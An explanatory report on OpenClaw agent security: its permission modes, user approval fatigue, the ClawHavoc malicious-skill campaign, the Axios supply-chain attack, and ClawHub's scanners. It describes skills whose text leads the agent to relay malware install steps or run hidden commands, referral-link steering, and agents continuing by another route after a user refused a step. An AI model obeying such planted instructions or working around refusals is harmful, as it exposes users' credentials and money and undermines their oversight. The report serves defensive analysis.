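| Harm still possible | Anything the account running OpenClaw can do | Misuse of allowed programs, misuse of tools other than the shell, and whatever the operator approves by mistake | Damage to the invoices, or disclosure of them through any network or messaging access that remains |

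Full access is the most convenient default because skills work immediately. A freelancer can leave a sorting skill running overnight and find the spreadsheet finished in the morning. But if the skill also contains instructions to look for passwords, full access lets the agent carry those out immediately as well.

With an allowlist, the freelancer has a chance to notice such a step only if it involves a shell command, because OpenClaw applies these approvals to commands on the host and not to its own file and messaging tools. A skill could therefore get the agent to read a document with the file tool and send it with the messaging tool without triggering a prompt. If a command needs approval and OpenClaw can't reach anyone to give it, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. This is the safe choice, but it stops the overnight run at the first unfamiliar step.

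The freelancer can reduce the prompts by allowing more, but a general permission for Python, say, lets the agent run any Python script, not just the one that extracts text. OpenClaw can also restrict the arguments if the operator writes a suitable rule. An optional setting automatically allows, on paired computers, any program that an installed skill refers to, so the skill's author helps write the list that is supposed to restrain the skill. Even careful operators may get the rules wrong. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw has allowlists for the whole installation, the agent, the session and the tool, with complex rules about which takes precedence.

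In the sandbox, the agent's tools see only a separate working folder at first, so the freelancer has to connect the invoice folder. OpenClaw refuses to connect certain system folders and the usual credential locations in a home directory. Once the freelancer connects the invoice folder, a malicious sorter can ruin the invoices, or leak them if it still has a way to send data, but it cannot reach the freelancer's other documents.

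The main drawback of a sandbox is the work of maintaining it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation. Maintenance is light for the invoice sorter, which needs only one set of folders and one spreadsheet, but much heavier for an assistant meant to handle whatever its user asks.

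None of the three settings restrains the native plug-in version, whose code doesn't go through the agent's tools.

### How people answer approval prompts

Good evidence supports OpenClaw's concern about interruptions, though the best measurements come from Claude Code, which used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Users may still have been reading the prompts, since most of the requests were probably for safe commands. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse things they stop to consider.

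A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

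One reason to discount these numbers a little is that the testers worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the freelancer would. Another is that Anthropic used the study to justify making its own reviewer the default. But low stakes can't easily explain why refusals declined within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The freelancer's 80 commands would go well past the point where the testers had almost stopped refusing anything.

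Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't measure how often automatic approval leads to damage.

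According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A line of shell code gives almost no information to someone who wants invoices filed. The paper also warns that choosing "always allow" silently widens what the system trusts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several permission requests and then watched the agent continue by another approach. They couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A long record of approvals for a plug-in is therefore poor evidence that the plug-in deserves them.

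Approval prompts can still be worth having. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites tests in which OpenClaw resisted 17% of attacks on its tool use when there was no human approval step, and between 19% and 92% when there was one. The benefit evidently ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the conditions.

These findings support OpenClaw's case against requiring a prompt before every command. They give much less support to unrestricted access, because a sandbox or a short list of permitted folders works even when no one is paying attention. Anthropic chose automated review, and on 14 August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Operators still have to turn on OpenClaw's similar mode themselves.

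### What practitioners and governments recommend

People who discuss OpenClaw's security online also recommend limiting access more often than they recommend asking for approval. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on more than 25,000 posts written in 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models selected 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. After a language model had filtered the 1,787 comments on these posts, the researchers found 315 that contained practical advice. These comments included 543 suggested defences, as some suggested more than one. Two people classified each defence independently, and a third settled disagreements.

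| Suggested defence | Share of the 543 suggestions |
|---|---|
| Access control and least privilege | 27% |
| Isolation of the environment | 17% |
| Monitoring and auditing | 14% |
| Trust in the supply chain, skills and plug-ins | 12% |
| Management of credentials | 10% |
| Human oversight and approval | 10% |
| Network restrictions | 10% |

One commenter wrote, "Create your own skills. Don't trust anything on that store." Another suggested giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only propose changes to code. This would limit what any add-on, including a malicious one, could do through the token, so more of the advice applies to add-ons than the 12% for skills and plug-ins.

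The shares measure how often people suggest a defence, not how well it works or how many of them use it. Reddit users who comment on security are also not typical operators. Akhond and colleagues also examined 180 security issues from OpenClaw's code repository and classified the weaknesses in both sources. Problems with access made up 35.3% of the 521 weaknesses. Unsafe execution, which includes skills and plug-ins that inherit the agent's privileges, made up 11.7%. The researchers treat these as reported concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They conclude that users often have to compensate for missing or weak safeguards, and that OpenClaw should build these safeguards into its defaults.

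Several governments have criticised the same defaults. On 5 February, Devdiscourse's *Security Alert* (2026) reported an early warning from China's industry ministry that default or poorly configured settings could expose systems to attacks and data leaks. On 10 March, China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued a broader advisory criticising the agent's "inherently weak default security configurations" (The Hacker News, 2026) and the privileged access it needs to do its work.

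According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), CNCERT also warned about malicious plug-ins and skills, noting that several OpenClaw add-ons had already proved malicious or potentially risky. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) lists stronger network isolation, better credential management and strict review of plug-in sources among the agency's recommendations. ThaiCERT, CNCERT's Thai counterpart, relayed the warning six days later in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), so its notice shouldn't count as a second, independent assessment.

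According to TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about*, the Dutch data protection authority advised organisations not to use experimental agents like OpenClaw on systems with sensitive or regulated data. It cited the combination of broad local access and an immature security model.

Singapore's IMDA has published the most detailed advice. It describes OpenClaw's configurations as permissive by default and warns that, without a sandbox, the agent can open any file that the user can. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one powerful agent, and restricting tools and skills to what each use requires. IMDA considers a skill trustworthy if it has publicly available source code, a known publisher or a verifiable build record, and advises against skills that request permissions beyond their stated purpose.

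Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) turned this guidance into a formal warning, the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). It recommends that individuals use a least-privileged account, choose skills from trusted sources with verifiable provenance, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises against installing the open-source version on devices that contain sensitive data, which for many people would rule out the computer where they most want an assistant.

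## How malicious add-ons reached users

Singapore's advice to choose skills from trusted sources was hard to follow in early February 2026, because ClawHub let almost anyone publish. According to The Hacker News, a publisher needed only a GitHub account that was at least a week old. These accounts are free, so the rule delayed an attacker by a week at most. The researcher Paul McCarty found no evidence that any security tool was scanning the listings. In OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), McCarty describes finding the first malicious skill within minutes. Many of the malicious skills had harmful instructions in plain text in their first paragraph.

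### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill that OpenSourceMalware dated appeared on 27 January and was a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. Attackers had published 28 malicious skills by 29 January, and they added hundreds more between 31 January and 2 February.

The security company Koi then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi (2026) judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 of those to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent named Alex helped with the audit and narrates the report, but the researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding.

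The 335 skills worked in nearly the same way. Each had a professional-looking description and a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program, which was actually malware, before using the skill. Windows users got a link to an archive that was password-protected to keep automated scanners from looking inside. Mac users got a link to a web page with a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands.

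Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, documents, Telegram chats, the keys developers use to log in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could also record keystrokes. McCarty's team thought the Mac program was probably a new strain of a different stealer, but described it as taking much the same data.

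Cryptocurrency users were the main target. Koi counted 111 wallet tools and trackers, 34 Polymarket bots and 15 tools for monitoring Ethereum fees. But the attackers also published 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, 28 skills that offered to keep other software up to date, and 17 for Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 had names like "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool. (These categories add up to slightly more than 335, so the individual figures are approximate.)

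ClawHub lacked familiar brands, so the attackers relied on volume. One publisher, hightower6eu, repeatedly uploaded the same skills with random letters at the end of their names, including 28 copies of an auto-updater. According to OpenSourceMalware, some of this publisher's skills were among the most downloaded on the site. Other skills in the campaign came with 500 to 700 lines of documentation. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, suggests that AI probably wrote this documentation.

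Antiy CERT also has a plausible explanation for why technically skilled people might fall for this. They would be suspicious of a program that arrived by email, but they are used to installing several extra components before an AI tool works, so one more prerequisite looks normal.

Six of the skills Koi found did not belong to the main campaign. Three used a similar lure, a fake authentication tool. Two had working code for searching Polymarket, with a line hidden in the middle that gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. The last, a weather skill, read the file where OpenClaw kept its API keys and sent the contents to an outside address. The Polymarket and weather skills contained the harmful code themselves, so the user didn't have to install anything else.

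### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

Suwansathit and colleagues examined one of the prerequisite skills in detail. An account named JordanPrater had published it as "yahoofinance", and someone reported it through OpenClaw's issue tracker.

Suppose a user installs the skill to look up share prices. The ordinary-looking instructions in its SKILL.md file present the skill as a finance tool and list one requirement, a helper program whose name sounds like part of OpenClaw. Stock data supposedly won't load without it.

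The user now asks the agent for a share price. OpenClaw has placed the skill's text in the model's context, and the model cannot reliably identify it as a stranger's work. Based on that text, a requirement appears to be missing, so the model responds with instructions on what to install and where to get it. The user is likely to trust these instructions because they come from their own assistant (a later section covers why that is so persuasive).

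The user then downloads and opens the helper on Windows, or pastes the command into Terminal on a Mac. The Mac command displays a harmless-looking web address, then fetches a program from the attacker's server. Antiy CERT examined a Mac program from the same campaign and found that it opens a box asking for the computer's password. Entering the password gives the malware further access. The skill has no code for retrieving share prices.

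This sequence is reconstructed from the skill's text and OpenClaw's design. A user who read the same instructions on the ClawHub page could have followed them without the agent's help.

The attacker didn't need a bug in any component, because each one worked as its developers intended. ClawHub distributed a file, OpenClaw loaded it, the model followed the file's instructions, and the operating system ran a program that the user had started. An update to OpenClaw's code therefore couldn't fix the problem the way it would fix an ordinary vulnerability.

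The skill file itself contained little for antivirus software to detect. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined a near-identical Yahoo Finance skill published by hightower6eu. VirusTotal runs files through many antivirus engines, and none flagged the package, which contained almost no code. However, the skill's instructions directed users to download other programs, and 16 engines recognised the final Mac program as malicious.

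OpenClaw's command controls didn't apply either. The allowlist, the approval prompts and the sandbox all act on the agent's tool calls, but here the agent only had to pass on some text, and the user pasted the command into Terminal. Even if an operator had sandboxed the agent and required approval for every command, the malware would still have run with the user's full rights.

The attack could also have worked through the agent. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes some of the early skills as instructing it to decode and run the hidden command. In that case, OpenClaw's sandbox might have kept the malware away from the user's passwords. An approval prompt would have let the user refuse, though it would have shown them a long string of encoded text. But under OpenClaw's default settings, the command could have run without a prompt.

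Restricting the agent helps against commands that the agent runs, but defending against instructions passed to a person means keeping the skill off the registry, warning the user, or blocking the malware once it reaches the computer.

### The maintainers' first response

OpenClaw was slow to react at first. McCarty's team tried several times to reach ClawHub's administrators and Peter Steinberger by email and on social media. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, Steinberger eventually replied that there was too much else to do. When McCarty wrote about this, most of the skills were still available in the project's public repository.

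The first technical change was a button for reporting skills. Any signed-in user could report a skill, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three different users had reported it.

That reporting rule suited a registry with an occasional bad skill, but a single publisher had uploaded hundreds of copies. OpenSourceMalware attributed 354 skills to hightower6eu. Hiding them all through reports alone would have taken at least 1,416 reports from at least 71 users, each using their full allowance. The attacker could then have opened another account and started again. Antiy CERT called the reporting feature necessary but far from sufficient.

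In practice the maintainers didn't rely on it. According to Antiy CERT, the project announced on 3 February that it had removed the malicious skills by hand, but two days later Antiy CERT could still open 60 malicious packages from another publisher. OpenClaw also appointed a security representative, Jamieson O'Reilly, who had demonstrated the danger by publishing a backdoored skill as a test. The project then began scanning new skills automatically, and the next section covers what the scans catch.

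### Competing counts of malicious skills

Several teams counted malicious skills on ClawHub at around the same time and got very different results. One of the lowest counts comes from *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It judged skills against the security non-profit OWASP's list of common risks in language-model software.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Sample | What it counted | Count |
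|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | Skills that a researcher confirmed as malicious | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 1 to 3 February | ClawHub, with no total given | Skills from seven publishers linked to malware | 386 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's historical repository, including removed packages | Malicious packages from 12 publishers | 1,184 |
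| Koi, update | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | Malicious skills found by continued scanning | 824 |
| *ClawdPwned* | Probably early February | 2,556 public skills | Skills "likely malicious" under the OWASP list | 49 |

The blockchain security company SlowMist gave yet another figure, 472.

Adding these numbers together would count many skills several times. For example, OpenSourceMalware lists a skill called reddit-trends because it installs malware, and *ClawdPwned* lists the same skill because it lets someone manipulate votes from multiple accounts.

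Counts of malicious skills from the publisher hightower6eu depend heavily on the method. VirusTotal had found 314 by 2 February and Antiy CERT counted 677 three days later, while OpenSourceMalware listed 354. VirusTotal counted only the skills it had analysed so far and noted that the number was still growing. Antiy CERT searched the repository's history, so it also found packages that were no longer on the site. The difference therefore doesn't show that the number of malicious skills doubled in three days, although the publisher may have uploaded more in that time.

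OpenSourceMalware's figure also has some inconsistencies. The text of its report describes 28 skills in a first wave and 386 in a second, but its table of publishers reaches 386 only by including accounts from the first wave. The table also lists two skills for one publisher, though the report elsewhere marks one of them as not currently malicious. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* covered an earlier version of the findings, which put the first wave at 14 or more. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the campaign, but the total is an approximate count made during a fast-moving investigation.

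The hardest gap to explain is between Koi, which found 12% of skills to be malicious, and *ClawdPwned*, which found about 2% in a sample of similar size. Timing is a likely reason. *ClawdPwned* gives OpenClaw's star count as 141,000, which fits the very start of February, and several of its named examples come from publishers in the first wave. If the researchers collected their sample before most of the mass uploads, they would have missed most of ClawHavoc. *ClawdPwned* also defines malicious skills differently, and includes a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own, which a search for known malware would probably miss.

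Only Koi's two figures come from the same team, and they show no clear trend. The number of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824, but their share fell from 12% to less than 8% because ClawHub had nearly quadrupled in size. It's unclear whether the 824 includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. If it does, the malicious share of skills available to install in mid-February was lower.

Most of these counts come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to make the problem look large. Koi's report, for example, introduces Koi's own tool for checking skills. But Koi and OpenSourceMalware published the names of the skills, and several teams independently found the same publishers and the same attack. The evidence is strong that ClawHub had hundreds of malicious skills in early February, but much weaker for any particular percentage.

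### Later waves on ClawHub

ClawHavoc continued after the first clean-up. By 16 February, Koi had found the campaign in every existing category of skill and identified about 25 new kinds of lure, including coding agents, PDF tools and fake security scanners.

In June 2026, Unit 42 published an analysis describing five malicious skills that users could download from ClawHub between February and May, even though ClawHub was already screening skills. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases can't be used to estimate what share of all ClawHub skills were malicious.

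Two of the five skills reused the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged, but with new malware and a new server. One account published both on 17 May as assistants for TradingView, a charting service, with the same false prerequisite and the same kind of link to a page of instructions. Until mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit had passed one skill and given no verdict on the other. One server from the original campaign was still delivering malware more than three months after researchers exposed it.

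A third skill, omnicogg, contained a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files. Omnicogg was still available in mid-May, although another security company had exposed it in March.

The other two skills made money without stealing passwords, and they are more interesting because they depend on having an agent to instruct.

One skill, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher earned commission while the user received what looked like impartial advice. Because the list was on an outside website, the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing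 the skill that ClawHub had checked.

The second, letssendit, got agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator would buy at the lowest price before distributing any tokens to the agents. When the token went on public sale, outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated buying for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme. The victims could include people who had never installed OpenClaw.

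It's debatable whether money-radar belongs in the same category as a password stealer. Plenty of websites earn undisclosed commission, and a user might lose only a slightly better deal. But whoever controls the referral links could easily replace them with links to a fake bank, without needing approval from the user or ClawHub.

Deleting a malicious skill doesn't necessarily end the attack. Unit 42 found that some of the early auto-updater skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker's server after the user removed the skill. A user who ran a fake prerequisite should therefore treat the whole machine as compromised and change any passwords and keys stored on it.

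### The poisoned Axios package

Malicious code can also arrive through a dependency, a library that a program needs to run. OpenClaw and its plug-ins have many dependencies, most of which the user never chooses or sees. In March 2026, attackers compromised one of the most popular, a JavaScript library called Axios that programs use to send web requests.

The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Jason Saayman, who maintains Axios, to a convincing Slack workspace. It had the company's branding and channels where supposed colleagues shared LinkedIn posts. The attackers eventually gained control of Saayman's npm account. The Hacker News reports that researchers attribute the operation to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

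On 31 March they used it to publish two new versions of Axios. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* explains that the malicious code was in a new dependency that both versions listed, not in Axios itself. A developer who inspected only the Axios code would therefore have found nothing wrong. The dependency's name resembled that of a known cryptography library. When npm installed the package, it automatically ran the package's installation script, which identified the operating system, downloaded a program that gave the attackers remote access, and then deleted its own traces.

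The poisoned versions of Axios were available for about three hours. ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog* relays SlowMist's assessment that people who built OpenClaw from its source code were safe. The project's lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency, specified older releases of Axios. But people who installed OpenClaw version 2026.3.28 directly from npm during that time could have received a poisoned version.

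Sonatype found the same malicious component in five releases of two npm packages that other publishers had uploaded with "openclaw" in their names. The security company Snyk warned that projects using either package were exposed even outside the three-hour window.

Axios is a widely used JavaScript library, not an OpenClaw add-on, so OpenClaw users were probably incidental victims. But a native plug-in brings its own dependencies into the Gateway process, so an honest author's plug-in can become dangerous if an attacker steals the account of someone who maintains one of those dependencies. OpenClaw's current rule against running dependencies' installation scripts would have stopped the one used here, but not malicious code that runs when the plug-in loads the dependency.

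### Downloads and confirmed victims

The number of people harmed is much less certain than the number of malicious skills. OpenSourceMalware put downloads of hightower6eu's skills at almost 7,000, and the 60 packages that Antiy CERT found still online had 14,285 downloads in total, but neither figure shows how many computers were infected.

Downloading a ClawHavoc skill did nothing until the user or their agent followed the false prerequisite. Some users would have noticed the strange request and stopped. One person could also have downloaded several copies, and the security teams that audited ClawHub presumably added some downloads. Attackers can inflate download counts too. O'Reilly did this with the test skill, and many real users then downloaded it because it looked popular. But someone who followed the instructions on a skill's web page could have been infected without downloading the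 skill.

The strongest evidence that malicious code ran on OpenClaw users' machines comes from the Axios attack. ThreatBook's *OpenClaw Users at Risk* reports that the company's monitoring software detected the code running during OpenClaw installations on both Windows and Mac computers, but doesn't give the number of machines. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, also say the attack reached OpenClaw installations, but they rely on ThreatBook's detection rather than independent evidence.

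According to VentureBeat, the security company Huntress confirmed that the Axios attack compromised at least 135 systems among its customers, the first of them 89 seconds after the malicious package appeared. It is not known how many of them ran OpenClaw. The count covers only Huntress's customers, so the total could be higher.

There is no comparable figure for ClawHavoc. The stolen passwords and wallets would be hard to trace back to a skill, especially for a victim who had installed the "helper" weeks earlier and never connected it to the theft. The attackers kept using the same method until at least May, so it's reasonable to assume that some of the thousands of downloads led to infections, but any victim count based on downloads would be a guess.

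## What registry checks catch and miss

ClawHub had no automatic screening when the first malicious skills appeared, but it now runs every new release through several scanners before anyone can install it. The scanners work best on known malware and are much less reliable when the only harmful part of a skill is an instruction. They can't check anything that changes after the scan.

### VirusTotal scanning from February 2026

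OpenClaw announced its first automatic check, developed in partnership with VirusTotal, while it was still dealing with ClawHavoc. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub computed a hash of each skill and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If there was no match, ClawHub uploaded the skill to Code Insight, a VirusTotal service that analyses files with a language model.

The second step matters more for skills, because a digest identifies only files that someone has already examined. A publisher who changes a skill's text slightly before each upload gets a new digest each time. According to VirusTotal (2026), Code Insight uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read the whole skill, starting from SKILL.md and including any scripts it refers to. It may therefore catch a fake prerequisite, which contains almost nothing an ordinary antivirus engine can detect.

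ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight rated benign, added a warning to those rated suspicious, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a well-hidden prompt injection might get through. All five malicious skills that Unit 42 found that spring were available while ClawHub was screening its listings.

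### The ClawScan pipeline

OpenClaw considers malware scanning a relatively solved problem, but not detecting what it calls agentic risk. Two of its examples are skills that a virus scanner isn't built to catch. One is described as summarising a user's logs but includes a script that sends them elsewhere. The other is not deceptive, but it directs the agent to a command-line tool that can wipe a live system if run with one wrong option.

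OpenClaw first had an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, look for such risks. It then worked with the chipmaker NVIDIA on a more open version of the system, called ClawScan. When someone publishes a new version of a skill, three scanners examine it:

- VirusTotal runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses.
- Static analysis searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords, without running anything.
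- SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, combines pattern checks with a language model that looks for hidden instructions, excessive access and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does.

A Codex agent reads all three sets of results, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and gives a verdict of Clean, Suspicious or Malicious. ClawScan also produces a Skill Card, which summarizes who published the skill, what it can do, where it came from and what the scan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information itself rather than relying on the publisher's description.

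According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. It doesn't penalise a skill just for being powerful, which is sensible because many useful skills need credentials or shell commands. But this check can't establish whether the invoice sorter that sends copies to a bookkeeping address is safe, because the skill's description matches its behaviour no matter who owns the address.

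By September ClawHub had added a fourth scanner for skills, Tencent's A.I.G. It can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains one until Tencent releases a fix.

### Which results block a release

ClawHub's current rules are stricter than those of February. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, as of November 2026, ClawHub holds each new release as pending and keeps it out of search, installation and downloads until it passes the automated checks. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

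Findings from static analysis, SkillSpector and A.I.G inform ClawScan's review but don't block a release on their own. OpenClaw now describes VirusTotal as "telemetry", meaning more evidence for that review. But in February, a malicious rating from VirusTotal's Code Insight was enough to block downloads.

Users see one of four labels on a listing: Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level shows how much power the add-on would have if it worked as intended. A publishing tool might be labelled Review with medium risk simply because it can post from the user's account. ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary, so a Pass doesn't necessarily mean the scanners found nothing.

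ClawHub also acts against publishers. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the registry checks accounts daily for signs of abuse and can send an automatic warning, then act against the account if the signs persist. A severe finding may also put a publisher on hold, so their later releases start out hidden. Publishers can appeal a ban, and moderators can lift a hold if the finding was a false alarm.

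These measures bring ClawHub close to mainstream registry practice. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes a similar system for npm, which also holds new packages during scanning and may offer an appeal if it blocks one. Honest publishers face a short delay, and GitHub advises them to adjust any automation that expects a package to be available immediately.

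### Scanner results for 67,453 skills

The best data on these scanners comes from their own developers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, presents scan results for the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May. A scanner "flagged" a skill if it rated the skill suspicious or malicious.

| ClawScan verdict | Versions | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
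|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 | 1,355 | 13,633 | 26,470 |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 | 3,053 | 19,209 | 5,333 |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 | 26 | 14 | 50 |

The scanners agreed much less than the researchers had expected. Of the 35,600 versions that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners agreed in flagging 468 versions, or 0.69% of all versions studied. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the versions that either of them had flagged.

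The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the versions that ClawScan judged malicious, probably because many included recognisable malware. SkillSpector flagged only 7% of those, but 75% of the versions ClawScan judged suspicious, where the usual concern was excessive access or poor disclosure. Scanner errors could also produce low agreement, and the two causes can't be separated using the published data because all its labels were assigned automatically.

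Individual cases show how hard these judgements are. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, but was still judged Clean because it openly describes what it does. A known OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling Roku television devices was judged Suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram without clear access control. ClawScan judged a browser automation skill Malicious because it promoted ways to get past websites' bot detection, though the skill might never harm the person who installs it.

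SkillSpector's warnings about data exfiltration, or sending data out, were slightly more common among clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996). Koc and colleagues explain that many legitimate skills send data somewhere, such as an email summariser that posts to a chat channel. The invoice sorter could well trigger the same warning and still be rated Clean. So could a malicious skill with a plausible description, so a Clean verdict isn't strong evidence that a skill sends data to the right place.

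### False alarms and circular labels

VirusTotal flagged 5,225 of the versions, but ClawScan classified only 150 of these (2.9%) as malicious. If ClawHub had blocked everything VirusTotal flagged, it would have blocked 1,847 skills that ClawScan labeled clean and let through 56 that ClawScan labeled malicious.

The proportion is low mainly because malicious skills are rare in this data. In an average batch of 10,000 versions, about 31 would have a malicious verdict. VirusTotal would flag 22 of them, but it would also flag about 750 (7.5%) of the other 9,969. Even if its false alarm rate fell to a tenth of that, it would still produce about 75 false alarms for every 22 real detections.

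This calculation is a little unfair to VirusTotal, because most of its flags meant only "suspicious". Xiong and Zhang found that 210 of its 4,853 flags in their June data were "malicious" ratings. Blocking only the items rated malicious would cause far fewer false alarms, though nobody has published how many of those 210 ratings were correct.

A bigger problem is that the 206 malicious verdicts come from ClawScan, which received VirusTotal's results before producing them. If ClawScan tends to label a skill malicious because VirusTotal flagged it, VirusTotal will appear to catch most malicious skills whether or not either scanner is right. The 206 also exclude any malicious skills that ClawScan missed.

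The 73% is therefore not VirusTotal's detection rate, and 206 is not the number of malicious skills on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard", ask others not to treat them as ground truth, and propose having people label a set of disputed cases.

### ClawHub's growth and a test against human judgement

Xiong and Zhang, at Monash University, had people check some of the cases. They also found that the number of ClawHub listings to check grew from 33,399 on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, a net gain of about 350 a day over 91 days.

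Users left little visible feedback on these skills. In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. ClawHub also stopped showing comment text during the study, which removed one way for users to warn each other.

The researchers' software found evidence of at least one privileged action in 85.06% of the skills it could read, most commonly running shell commands (58%) and using the network (57%). The software mostly searched for patterns in the text, and a web address alone counted as network access. The figure therefore shows that most skills at least mention something worth reviewing, but not that most are dangerous.

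To test the scanners, Xiong and Zhang needed listings for which reviewers could read exactly the files the scanners had examined. Of the 61,990 listings with a clear result from all three scanners, they kept the 276 whose current version matched a copy in their March archive, file by file. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154.

They drew 180 cases from this pool, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, and included every combination of scanner flags. Two reviewers with software experience read all 180 without seeing the scanners' results and then settled their disagreements. They decided that 69 had a definite problem that a person should look into and the other 111 did not.

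The researchers then weighted each case by the number of similar cases it stood for in the pool. For example, if they had sampled 15 of the 30 cases in a group, each would count twice. The resulting rates describe the pool of 276, not all of ClawHub. The pool contains only skills that had not changed since March, so the scanners might do better or worse on newer or frequently updated ones.

| Scanner | Problem cases it flagged (sensitivity) | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with (precision) | Unproblematic cases it left alone (specificity) |
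|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

The best scanner missed nearly two in five of the problem cases. That scanner may be ClawScan's own review rather than SkillSpector, since it raised roughly 22,900 flags across the registry, which is closer to ClawScan's total than to SkillSpector's. After weighting, reviewers found problems in 24.16% of the cases that no scanner had flagged.

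The reviewers' standard was much broader than malice and included concerns about privacy, data integrity and money, so their finding does not mean that a quarter of the unflagged skills were malware. The broader standard also explains why they agreed with about half of VirusTotal's flags, while ClawScan judged only 2.9% of the flagged versions malicious.

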